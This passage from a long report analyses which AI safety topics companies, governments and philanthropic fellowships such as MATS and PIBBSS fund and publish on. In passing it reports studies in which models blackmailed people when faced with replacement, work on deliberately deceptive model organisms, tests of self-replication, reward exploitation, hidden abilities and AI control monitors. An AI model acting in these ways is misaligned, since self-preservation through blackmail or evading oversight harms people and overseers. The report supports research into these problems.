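| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it |
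| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Keep a model safe even if it tries to misbehave |

The top four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The largest category is the hardest to separate from ordinary product development. Its main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so a company with no interest in safety would still want to improve the technique.

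The count missed some papers. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated, in comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, that it left out about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. Delaney replied that most of the papers Conmy listed didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. Adding the five papers would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28% without changing the ranking. Conmy also thought the human feedback category was too broad, because it included almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" a model.

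The findings of zero papers are less reliable than the large percentages. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety, but its rules excluded Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate that Google DeepMind had already published. The company also had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stood to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives: safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful.

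Research on robustness can protect a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators and make its products more useful to customers. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its new Bing chatbot threatened users, and a more robust system would have avoided this. Regulators may demand proof that a driverless car can cope with unfamiliar roads, and customers can use a reliable system for more valuable work. Companies have less direct incentives to research interpretability. Few customers will notice it, but some governments may require AI decisions to be explainable, and engineers who understand a model may be able to improve it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its own history and values may explain them better than incentives that all three companies share.

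Model organisms do badly on the same test. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model and publishes the results may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. The company may also be easier to sue after an accident, because there is proof it knew what could go wrong. One commenter on the study objected that this depends on what the company expects to find. If its researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would be an argument for less regulation.

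Companies have less reason to pay for multi-agent safety because, when agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be unclear who is to blame. During the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs interacted in ways their owners hadn't predicted and helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. If agents from five AI companies caused something similar, each company could blame the other four.

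Safety by design is far from being usable in any product. One version aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. That is very hard with deep learning, the method behind current models, and companies have little reason to abandon a method that works commercially.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three areas (model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design) might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, universities or other outsiders. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Control was a surprising choice, since it had no papers and little obvious commercial value, and the reader who had objected about model organisms also asked why it wasn't on the neglected list. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that control doesn't conflict with companies' interests,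 so companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

The study doesn't advise funders to avoid every topic that companies cover. A company that writes its own safety tests has a reason to make them easy to pass, and a contractor that wants the company's business may have the same reason. Governments and philanthropists may therefore do well to fund evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them.

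### The forecast two years later

Anthropic's fellows have since done the kind of research that companies were expected to avoid, including the subliminal learning study described earlier. In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

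Anthropic now uses both projects to advertise the fellowship and lists model organisms among the areas its mentors cover. Fear of bad publicity evidently deterred Anthropic less than the forecast assumed. The blackmail study also tested other companies' models, which may have helped because the results didn't single out its sponsor.

The forecast allowed for this exception, noting that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue with them against the company's incentives. It could still be right about companies in general, because these projects all come from one company. But a donor who planned in 2024 to fund model organisms, expecting companies to neglect them, has less reason to do so now. Anthropic also offers mentors in AI control, so the prediction that companies would take up control research looks right so far.

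Google DeepMind has moved into multi-agent safety more openly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at the company, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in any single agent. Testing each agent separately could then miss the danger. They propose virtual economies, wholly or partly sealed off from the real one, in which agents trade under market rules with audits, reputations and oversight.

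Google DeepMind then helped to raise money for outside research on multi-agent AI safety. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in June, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British research agency, and with support from Google.org. Researchers could propose realistic test environments for groups of agents, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, or ways to monitor agents once they are in use. The funders expect to announce the winners this autumn. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of the $10 million it is contributing, so donors may be paying for much of it.

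The funding call's terms fit the reasoning behind the forecast. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders will ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. For-profit companies can join a project but can't lead one. Grants run up to $1 million over one or two years and can pay for doctoral students, so the call may also bring new researchers into the area.

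The multi-agent part of the forecast cannot be settled, because it concerned what would happen without outside help, and that help has now come. Google DeepMind has shown more interest than its record in the 2024 count suggested, but it also says that no lab can solve the problem alone.

The available figures on safety by design cover the whole field rather than companies specifically. They are for agent foundations, a branch of this research that tries to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" precisely enough to build safer systems on them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60% as researchers turned to chat models.

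The share of safety papers on agent foundations may have fallen only because the number of papers on other subjects grew. The 2020 percentages would fit a total of just 34 safety papers, six of them on agent foundations. If there were about 1,000 safety papers in 2025, the 0.6% on agent foundations would again be six.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long been one of the main supporters of agent foundations, also moved away from it. The institute doubted that useful results would come in time. ARIA, however, committed £59 million to research on proofs of safety. Besides looking at what companies do, a donor considering safety by design therefore has to ask whether a government is already paying for it and whether the approach is likely to succeed. Delaney and colleagues did not assess the likelihood of success, and they warned readers not to choose grants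 on their findings alone.

A proper test of the forecast would repeat the 2024 search on newer papers. The newer count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* extends to 2025 but doesn't separate safety topics, so it can't show which have grown. A commenter listed more than a dozen Anthropic posts that the count had apparently missed, including the subliminal learning study and a public copy of a model organism. The author agreed that a second version should include them.

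### Harms after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety than the 2024 study, which covered technical research on preventing large-scale harm before a model's release. The 2025 paper also included policy research, everyday reliability and problems that appear once people use a product, such as a chatbot that invents facts or encourages an unhealthy attachment.

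Researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they gave each institution a fraction of the credit.

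Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers had titles or abstracts containing words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors.

These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. The study's breakdown implies that roughly 110 of the matching papers also counted as safety research, or about a sixth of the safety papers from both groups. A sixth is still a modest share, but it suggests less extreme neglect than the 4% figure does.

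Universities also gave these topics little attention, so the figures don't show that companies are unusual in neglecting them. Companies and universities differ more clearly on some individual topics. Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but 53 on misinformation to the companies' eight, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' nine. On accuracy, which covered invented facts and coding errors, companies published almost as many papers as universities, 24 to 28. Customers notice these errors, so the incentive to make products useful should be strongest here.

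The keyword search was crude. For example, it found medical papers through terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", and would have missed a study of diagnosis that used none of them. The authors also didn't collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted the company's research.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. Many donors to AI safety got involved because they were worried about those catastrophes. These donors may agree that companies publish too little about copyright and still not think that a safety fellowship should fill the gap.

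Manipulation is closer to a shared concern, because a system that can persuade people to do dangerous things could contribute to a catastrophe as well as to everyday harm. The study found only six company papers and 16 university papers that matched its search terms for behavioural risks, and none dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. It didn't cover government research, but UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists the risk that AI will manipulate, persuade or deceive people as one of the institute's six areas of focus.

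### What employers and governments say they want

Published papers show what employers studied a year or more ago. The priorities of their newer programmes are a better guide to what a newcomer would work on now.

| Programme | Stated priorities | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Oversight of advanced models, robustness and control, model organisms, interpretability, security, model welfare | Empirical projects proposed by Anthropic mentors |
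| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable safeguards, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse | Mainly empirical and technical |
| UK AISI's own research | Cyber misuse, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Tests of leading models, studies of threats, safeguards |
| Alignment Project | Preventing harmful actions by AI, and designing systems that don't attempt them | Anything from pure theory to experiments |

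Commercial incentives alone don't seem to explain the Anthropic list. Model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, is unlikely to make Claude more useful to businesses. The 2024 study left companies' values out of its analysis, partly because profit might come to matter more as the financial stakes grew. Values still seem to affect Anthropic's choice of topics.

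OpenAI's fellowship includes ethics, which has had little place in the company's own work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) compared how often different terms appeared in 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. Safety and risk dominated both collections, while ethics remained marginal throughout. The fellowship could broaden what OpenAI supports, but it may define "ethics" narrowly. *Whose Safety?* found that almost half of the ethics papers at two leading machine-learning conferences are about privacy, which OpenAI lists separately from ethics. At conferences devoted to AI ethics, more of the papers deal with governance, accountability and public participation. The first cohort's projects will show which of these topics OpenAI meant to include.

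Staff at UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, concentrate on severe harms, threats to national security, and solutions that a state body is best placed to deliver. They have built more than 80 automated tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks, and 50 tasks that measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. These tests provide some of the independent testing that Delaney and colleagues wanted as a check on companies.

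The Alignment Project, which the institute runs with other funders, is much more open. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and researchers may also propose others. *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the call for proposals from co-funder CIFAR, includes cryptography, probability, economics and cognitive science as well as interpretability and the later stages of model training.

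Many of these questions start from the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that is more capable than they are. One proposal is to have weaker AI systems help. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks mathematicians to find out when this can be guaranteed to work and when it can't. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* explains that economists would treat the AI systems as strategic players and look for incentives that lead them to behave well. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* focuses on the human supervisors, whose limited attention, biases and moral blind spots can introduce errors into a model's training.

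Other questions are closer to the companies' own work. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* proposes research on why a model that did well in training may behave unsafely in a new setting. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes combining theory with tests of whether agents exploit their rewards or hide their abilities during training.

A mathematician who wants to prove theorems about oversight would be a poor fit for either company's fellowship but could join a project funded by a government-run grant. Treating companies and governments as one group would obscure this difference and exaggerate how much theory is left for donors to support.

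OpenAI itself thinks outsiders should do some of this work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explains its grant to the Alignment Project by saying that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. It wants independent researchers to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, and argues that such research would be especially valuable if today's main methods stopped working as models improved.

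This supports the forecast that companies would do little foundational research themselves. It also suits OpenAI, because a $7.5 million grant costs much less than a large theory department. Even if OpenAI's money doesn't affect which projects win, a researcher who hopes to work there later may prefer a topic that interests the company.

### Research that stays private

Researchers may be working actively on a topic even if they have published no papers about it. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. The results could help competitors, foreign governments or people trying to get round its safeguards, or the researchers might not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

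Companies are more likely to keep some kinds of research private than others. A defence against jailbreaks may stop working once attackers can read how it works, so companies probably do more robustness research than they publish. Work on honesty can make a product more accurate, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep it private. Interpretability research is less sensitive, and companies have more reason to publish it because it impresses potential recruits. Counting papers can therefore overstate companies' interest in interpretability relative to robustness.

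Companies also change their publication policies, so a fall in a company's safety papers could mean that it is doing less safety research, or only that it is publishing less of everything. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its staff have shifted from pure research towards its Gemini models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the same pattern.

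Secrecy distorts comparisons with capabilities research even more. A commenter on the same study argued that leading companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety work. If a company has 100 safety researchers who publish half their results and 900 other researchers who publish a tenth of theirs, safety will make up more than a third of its papers but only a tenth of its researchers. The commenter concluded that nobody could measure safety's true share from public data.

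Government research has the same problem. UK AISI says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because its work is too sensitive, and its agenda gives no details of its work on dangerous science. A foundation could pay for a study that the institute has already done, and neither would know about the duplication.

Some apparent gaps in published research are still real. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the shortage of papers on agent foundations, because publishing that kind of theory reveals little that competitors could use. Repeating private work can also be worthwhile. If one company has secretly found a good defence and an outside researcher publishes a similar one, other companies can use it. But before funding work on a sensitive topic, a foundation should ask researchers at the companies and UK AISI what they already know, even if they can answer only in general terms.

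### Models, computing and data

Even where companies have left a gap, outsiders may not be able to fill it. OpenAI says frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing. Their staff can change how a model is trained and see the effect, while outsiders usually get only the finished model. UK AISI is partly an exception, because it tests some models before release.

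This advantage varies greatly by topic. Researchers can study interpretability without the largest models, and Delaney and colleagues think the subject suits universities well. A proof in complexity theory may need no model. An outsider with enough money for computing could repeat much of the blackmail study, since it tested how existing models behaved in a simulation. But she would find it very hard to test a new safeguard during the training of a frontier model unless the company gave her access.

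Companies may gain a further advantage as AI systems take over more of the research, because they can use their newest models on safety problems months before anyone else. An independent group might then fall behind even on topics where it has equally good researchers and plenty of computing power.

Data is the scarce resource for research on the harms that Strauss and colleagues studied. Companies can see how millions of people use a chatbot, which conversations go wrong and whether a change helps. Outside researchers mostly rely on press reports, public tests and small collections of old conversations. Companies have a reason not to share detailed records, because the records can expose them to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers secure access to anonymised records, with legal protection for those who share and study them. Without such access, a foundation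 could train 50 people to study chatbot addiction and they would still be unable to measure how common it is.

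## Do independent programmes lead researchers to different questions?

Employers have left some questions largely to others, such as how to define an "agent" precisely enough to build a safe one. An independent programme helps with such a question if it persuades someone who would otherwise have chosen another topic to work on it. No programme seems to have measured how often this happens. But MATS and PIBBSS, a smaller fellowship, have published a good deal about who supervises their fellows and who picks the projects, which gives some idea of how much these programmes could change what researchers work on.

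### How a programme could change what someone studies

Suppose our software engineer applies to MATS with a vague interest in why chatbots flatter their users. If MATS admits her instead of someone who wants to work on treaties, it changes the mix of research without changing anyone's interests. Evidence of this selection effect would be a difference between the topics that applicants name and the topics that admitted fellows name.

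A fellow's mentor probably influences her choice of research question more than anything else, because mentors propose most of the projects. If so, fellows who arrived with similar interests should write about different things depending on whom they worked with. People apply to mentors whose work they already like, so comparing two mentors' fellows wouldn't prove this. Studying fellows whose first-choice mentor had no room for them would be a fairer test.

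What a fellow learns about AI risk could also change her research topic. Her concern might shift from models that flatter users to models that deceive their overseers. Surveys before and after the programme would show this change, preferably with another a year later, when the excitement of a summer in Berkeley has worn off. If the people she met had influenced her, she might write papers or start an organisation with fellows from outside her own project. If the programme had broadened her idea of which jobs were possible, she would consider employers at the end that she hadn't considered when she applied.

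Some of this evidence exists for MATS. In the unsigned selection analysis attributed to MATS, references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. The analysis also recommends keeping a score for how well applicants explain how their research would reduce risk. People who do well on both already know the field and largely share its view of the dangers, so MATS has less room to change their thinking.

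The programme does make fellows think about risk. MATS (2025) expected them to have taken an introductory alignment course before they started. They then had to write a research plan that described how AI might cause a particular harm and how their project would help prevent it. This could easily lead someone to drop a topic that was merely interesting. But MATS doesn't seem to have published any survey of fellows' beliefs before and after the programme, so it isn't clear how many fellows did so.

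### Tracks and mentors at MATS

Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution at the start of 2026 that MATS had five tracks. Fellows on the empirical track run experiments on AI models, and those on the theory track use mathematics to study agents and how they interact. The policy and strategy track is for research that officials could act on, while technical governance covers questions such as how to check that a company is following a safety rule. Compute infrastructure includes tracking where AI chips are and protecting powerful models from theft.

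MATS added two tracks in autumn 2026, one for people who want to found organisations or do field-building and one for biosecurity. It has also renamed and rearranged some of the others. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the other five tracks are now empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security. The empirical track is the largest.

Within a track, the choice of mentors largely determines the topics. For the winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had 87 prospective mentors, who asked for 223 fellows in total, but it had room for only about 80. Twelve advisers rated the mentors out of ten, mostly in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of seven or more, then chose some of those between five and seven to keep the research varied. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them.

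The table shows the results and the rough shares Kidd gave for the programme running a year later. MATS used an older set of categories for these figures. "Agency" includes agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and research on how AI could learn human values.

| Research area | Mentors who applied, 2024–25 | Mentors accepted | Fellows | Share of programme a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
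| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 (31%) | 18% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 (23%) | 26% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 (22%) | 27% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 (13%) | 12% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 (10%) | 10% |
| Security | – | – | – | 9% |

The advisers clearly affected the mix of research areas. MATS accepted 61% of the mentors who wanted to supervise oversight and control but only 29% of those in interpretability. Agency made up about an eighth of the programme in both years. By comparison, agent foundations made up 0.6% of safety papers in 2025, and the 2024 count of company papers included none on multi-agent safety. "Agency" is a broader category than either, but MATS seems to devote a larger share of its work to these subjects than employers do.

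It is less clear that MATS tries to change the field's priorities. Kidd compares it to an index fund, with a broad portfolio and a few long shots. An index fund holds more of whatever the market already values, and MATS similarly relies on a committee of leading researchers and heads of organisations, which has since grown to between 20 and 40 members, to choose mentors. If the field moves towards the topics companies prefer, the committee will probably move with it. Kidd admits that the committee may be biased, which is why MATS also makes "diversity picks" and sets minimum numbers for some areas. Those picks are the most likely to change which questions researchers study, because an ordinary vote of experts would have left those mentors out.

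The MATS committee has tended to give governance researchers relatively low ratings, even though many of its members work on governance. Kidd thinks governance research may be harder to do well, and says that other programmes already specialise in it. Because of these ratings, a fellow who would be happy in either field is more likely to find a technical place at MATS than a governance one.

### How many mentors work for frontier companies?

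MATS doesn't seem to publish the share of its mentors who work for frontier companies, but its pages allow a rough estimate. Its page *Anthropic*, which covers one research group, or "stream", lists 11 mentors, all at Anthropic. Kidd names three more at Google DeepMind, and two others, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, ran streams in summer 2026. That makes at least 16, about a sixth of the summer programme's 100 mentors, although the lists come from different months.

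The true share is probably higher. Researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind run at least four of the nine streams that MATS describes on its empirical track for autumn 2026. Eight of the 12 mentors MATS named when advertising its winter 2025–26 programme worked for a frontier company, though a programme naturally advertises its most famous mentors. The theory and policy tracks probably have far fewer. A reasonable guess for the whole programme is between a sixth and a half.

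Counting mentors also understates the influence of the busiest ones. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, roughly a tenth of everyone who has been through the programme.

In its Anthropic stream, MATS is barely independent of the company. Anthropic runs a session at the start where its researchers pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, then submit their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Anthropic's own fellowship uses almost the same process. Donors who fund places in the stream may still add something, because MATS can arrange American visas and Anthropic doesn't sponsor them for its own fellows. Fellows can also pitch their own projects, but a donor who wants people to work on questions Anthropic wouldn't choose is unlikely to get much of that work from this stream.

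The stream was broader in summer 2026. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects to the same fellows, who could at least compare what companies and non-profits thought was important.

Mentors outside the companies can be just as directive. Redwood assigns projects by default, although it will consider other ideas. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, chooses projects with each fellow according to its own research goals. Fellows there can't study whatever they like, but they work on a non-profit's agenda instead of a company's, which matters more for a donor interested in the direction effect.

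Fellows have more freedom in the extension, where MATS (2026) expects them to work with a high degree of autonomy. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. However, it awards extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who wants one has a reason to stick with her mentor's topic until she gets it.

A mentor's employer is also an imperfect guide to what fellows research. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind is associated with a stream on "shard theory", which treats a model's motives as a collection of impulses triggered by different situations, instead of one overall goal. The stream has helped develop steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity, and gradient routing, which confines what a model learns about a subject to one part of its network. At Anthropic, Kyle Fish supervises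 fellows on model welfare. Some company researchers may well use MATS to try ideas they can't find time for at work. If so, the programme can have a direction effect even when the mentor works for a company.

### A programme built around less common agendas

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits people who study intelligence or complex behaviour in other fields. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but has kept the old name for its fellowship.

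The fellowship lasts about three months and mainly takes people who have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. According to PIBBSS (2026), they may come from neuroscience, ecology, physics, linguistics, political theory or the humanities. Each fellow works with a mentor on a project that connects their field with AI safety. About 20 researchers will join the next cohort, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 and pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation.

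MATS mostly takes people with general technical skills and has them work on a mentor's problem, while PIBBSS starts from what a researcher already knows. A mathematician who joins Anthropic's fellowship has to become an experimenter, but at PIBBSS she can keep doing mathematics. PrincInt has also recruited for two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto, where researchers use ideas from physics and geometry to explain how neural networks learn.

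PIBBSS has supported research that applies computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to language models. If a process switches between hidden states and its signals only partly reveal the current one, an ideal predictor would keep a running estimate of the hidden state. The theory predicts the geometric pattern these estimates should form. In a 2024 paper, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small network on data from such a process and found the predicted pattern in its internal activity. PIBBSS cited the paper as evidence in a fundraising appeal to support more researchers.

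Shai now works at Simplex, which develops this approach and remains separate from the frontier companies. He and his colleague Paul Riechers are also mentors at MATS, so donors have supported the idea at one programme and its spread at another. But MATS lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded, so a funder who added up the two programmes' achievements would count Simplex twice. Kidd describes the work as promising but something of a long shot.

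PIBBSS also lists a paper on using tort law, which lets people sue for harm, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Gabriel Weil began it during the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship. No frontier company ran a large safety fellowship at the time, let alone one for lawyers. But Weil was a law professor and might have written about AI liability without the fellowship, so PIBBSS may not deserve full credit for the paper.

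Even PIBBSS has had trouble keeping its topics unusual. After its 2024 fellowship, it singled out advances in interpretability, already one of the most popular subjects in the field, and said it wanted a better balance of research directions. The following year it added a track on cooperation between AI systems.

MATS may also train nearly as many people in these subjects as PIBBSS does. If 12% of a 120-person MATS programme works on agency, that is about 14 people, compared with 20 in a whole PIBBSS cohort. The two groups probably have different backgrounds, because the philosophers and biologists whom PIBBSS looks for would find it harder to get into MATS, which still relies heavily on coding tests.

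### From non-profits to employers

If independent work changes what employers study, some of today's standard topics should have started outside those employers. Dangerous-capability evaluations are an example. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, began as a donor-funded team at the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, and found that it could not. Staff at UK AISI have since built their own tests for the same problem with public funding, and OpenAI's fellowship lists evaluation among its priorities.

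Training programmes helped supply the people for this work. One MATS alumnus, who had no academic background, worked as a contractor for METR on the GPT-4 tests, according to an archived MATS alumni page. He then co-founded PRISM Eval, a company that builds automated attacks to find weaknesses in AI models. But the agenda came from a research group, not from him, and a donor could have supported that group without paying for any recruitment or training.

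AI control has a similar history. In one control technique, a weaker model that developers trust checks a stronger model's work before any of it takes effect. The 2024 study of company papers found none on control, and researchers at Redwood, a non-profit, did much of the early work. Open Philanthropy was one of Redwood's major funders. MATS contributed junior researchers, including an undergraduate who worked on control with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and planned to continue after the summer.

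Companies have since taken up control enthusiastically. Mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer it at MATS, and Kidd thinks that most of the field's money and staff now go to control or to the related plan of getting AI systems to do alignment research. The idea spread partly through people changing jobs. Fabien Roger, for instance, moved from Redwood to Anthropic, where he still studies control.

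A donor would hope to see this, but companies might have developed control on their own once they had agents to supervise. Kidd makes the same point about training models on human ratings, which he suspects someone else would soon have developed if the original researchers hadn't. An outside group that only speeds up a method's adoption deserves less credit than one that develops a method companies would never have found.

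Employers have shown much less interest in agent foundations. In summer 2026 MATS offered a stream with Abram Demski on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He looked for fellows with both philosophical and mathematical skill, because someone with only mathematical skill might prove theorems that don't matter. Demski has also mentored at PIBBSS, as has John Wentworth, another theorist. Donors fund both programmes. Governments have funded related theory through the Alignment Project and ARIA, but fellows who want to continue in agent foundations after their programme have few employers to apply to.

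Agent foundations offers the best chance of a large direction effect, because hardly any company fellowship would lead someone to it. It is also the riskiest of these bets. Organisations spending their own money have decided that evaluations and control are worth using, but they have not done the same for agent foundations. Employers may be wrong to ignore it, or they may ignore it because it doesn't work.

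MATS can claim a more direct part in some smaller agendas. It says its fellows have helped to develop activation engineering (the study of steering vectors and similar methods) and developmental interpretability (the study of how structure forms inside a model during training). "Helped to develop" could mean anything from proposing the original idea to running a later experiment, but in either case the programme's own participants worked on these agendas while they were taking shape.

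### Donors' preferences

Independence from companies doesn't make a programme neutral. The 12 advisers who rated MATS mentors for winter 2024–25 included grantmakers as well as researchers. MATS at first kept their names private to get honest ratings, but later named ten after a reader objected that nobody could check the process. Two of the ten, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked for frontier companies. Donors can therefore influence research topics through the programmes they fund and the mentors their staff help to choose.

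MATS had several donors in 2024, including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute. But these donors mostly belong to the same small community, and much of their money goes to topics that company safety teams also favour. If a donor and a company both think control is the most important problem, their programmes will lead people to the same questions even if no company interferes.

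Donors support some unusual work. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS fellowship in April 2025, about seven times the amount of an earlier $239,000 grant it made, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, was evidently willing to pay neuroscientists and philosophers to look for ideas that its other grantees might miss.

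Donors also make different mistakes from companies. A foundation has no commercial reason to neglect a topic, but it may overrate one because its staff and advisers all read the same arguments. Having both kinds of funder probably leaves fewer topics without support. The benefit shrinks if foundations hire their advisers from companies, or if companies hire so much of the field that few independent experts remain.

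### Do participants choose topics that lead to company jobs?

A fellow may follow a company's agenda without being told to. If she wants to work at Anthropic, she has good reason to choose a project that Anthropic will find useful and a mentor whose reference it will trust. In a career survey from the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS fellows were most interested in Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader doubted that these were the best places for most fellows, and suggested government institutes, METR or new organisations instead.

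Few MATS fellows who wanted to join a frontier company seem to have done so quickly. MATS followed up a group of fellows from its spring 2024 extension, probably about 18 people, judging by the percentages. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but about five months later MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and had done so. A third were doing independent research, and 22% were studying for a doctorate. The companies were smaller then, and five months isn't long, so today's fellows may do better.

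This result doesn't remove the worry about incentives, because a fellow can spend a year on company-friendly research and still not get the job. It may make the worry more serious, since the unsuccessful applicants have experience in subjects that companies already cover. The programme can reduce the pressure by showing people other options. A fellow who shares a house with someone starting a non-profit may start to see that as normal. The new founding track could have the same effect, but it is too recent to judge.

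MATS could test how much career hopes affect fellows' choice of topic by asking which project they would choose if employers valued all projects equally. The answers would be hypothetical, but large differences between those projects and the ones fellows picked would suggest that career hopes influence their choices.

### Do alumni keep the agendas they trained in?

A later job may reverse a programme's effect on which questions a researcher studies. Someone could spend a summer on agent foundations, then take a job at OpenAI and never return to the subject. The alumni surveys that MATS has published, or that others attribute to it, cover employers, funding and publications. None seems to report whether alumni still work on the topic they studied in the programme.

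Individual cases support both answers. Marius Hobbhahn worked on interpretability at MATS under a mentor from Anthropic. He then founded Apollo Research, and Kidd now lists him among the programme's evaluation mentors, so his MATS topic evidently didn't determine his later one. Timaeus, another organisation that MATS alumni co-founded, has stayed with developmental interpretability, and its researchers have returned to MATS to teach it.

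Founders are probably the most likely to keep an unusual agenda, because they can hire and raise money for it, while an employee has to persuade a manager. If so, a programme that produces five founders of new research groups may do more to diversify the field than one that teaches 50 future company employees about a neglected topic. Those employees might still bring some ideas with them, as Roger took his interest in control to Anthropic, but control was useful to a company, and other neglected topics may not be.

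The papers graduates had already written would remain even if every graduate later changed subject. Those papers may be enough to justify a place on the programme if they are good and nobody else would have done the work. They are a much weaker justification if the programme's main purpose was to build a group of people who would keep working on the problem for years.

Much of the missing evidence is already public. MATS participants have co-authored more than 200 papers, so a researcher could classify each person's first paper from the programme by topic and compare it with what they published two years later. The comparison should separate people who joined companies from those who went to universities or non-profits. Company employees often can't publish, so the researcher would need to interview some of them about what they work on.

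It is harder to find out what MATS researchers would have studied without the programme, but selection for summer 2026 may have created a small natural experiment. The unsigned selection analysis lists three mentors' streams that dropped out before or during selection. Some applicants who wanted those mentors may have ended up with others. If they are still working on their new mentors' topics in 2028, rather than the ones they first applied for, the change of mentor probably caused the change of topic.

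## What would be lost if philanthropic funders withdrew?

A foundation that stops paying for a technical fellowship because Anthropic runs one is relying on Anthropic to keep running it. Companies and governments can change their plans in weeks, but a good fellowship takes years to build, so donors who leave may not be able to return in time to fill the gap. Donors also support some work, such as checking on the companies, that no employer has an obvious reason to train people for.

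### OpenAI's safety teams

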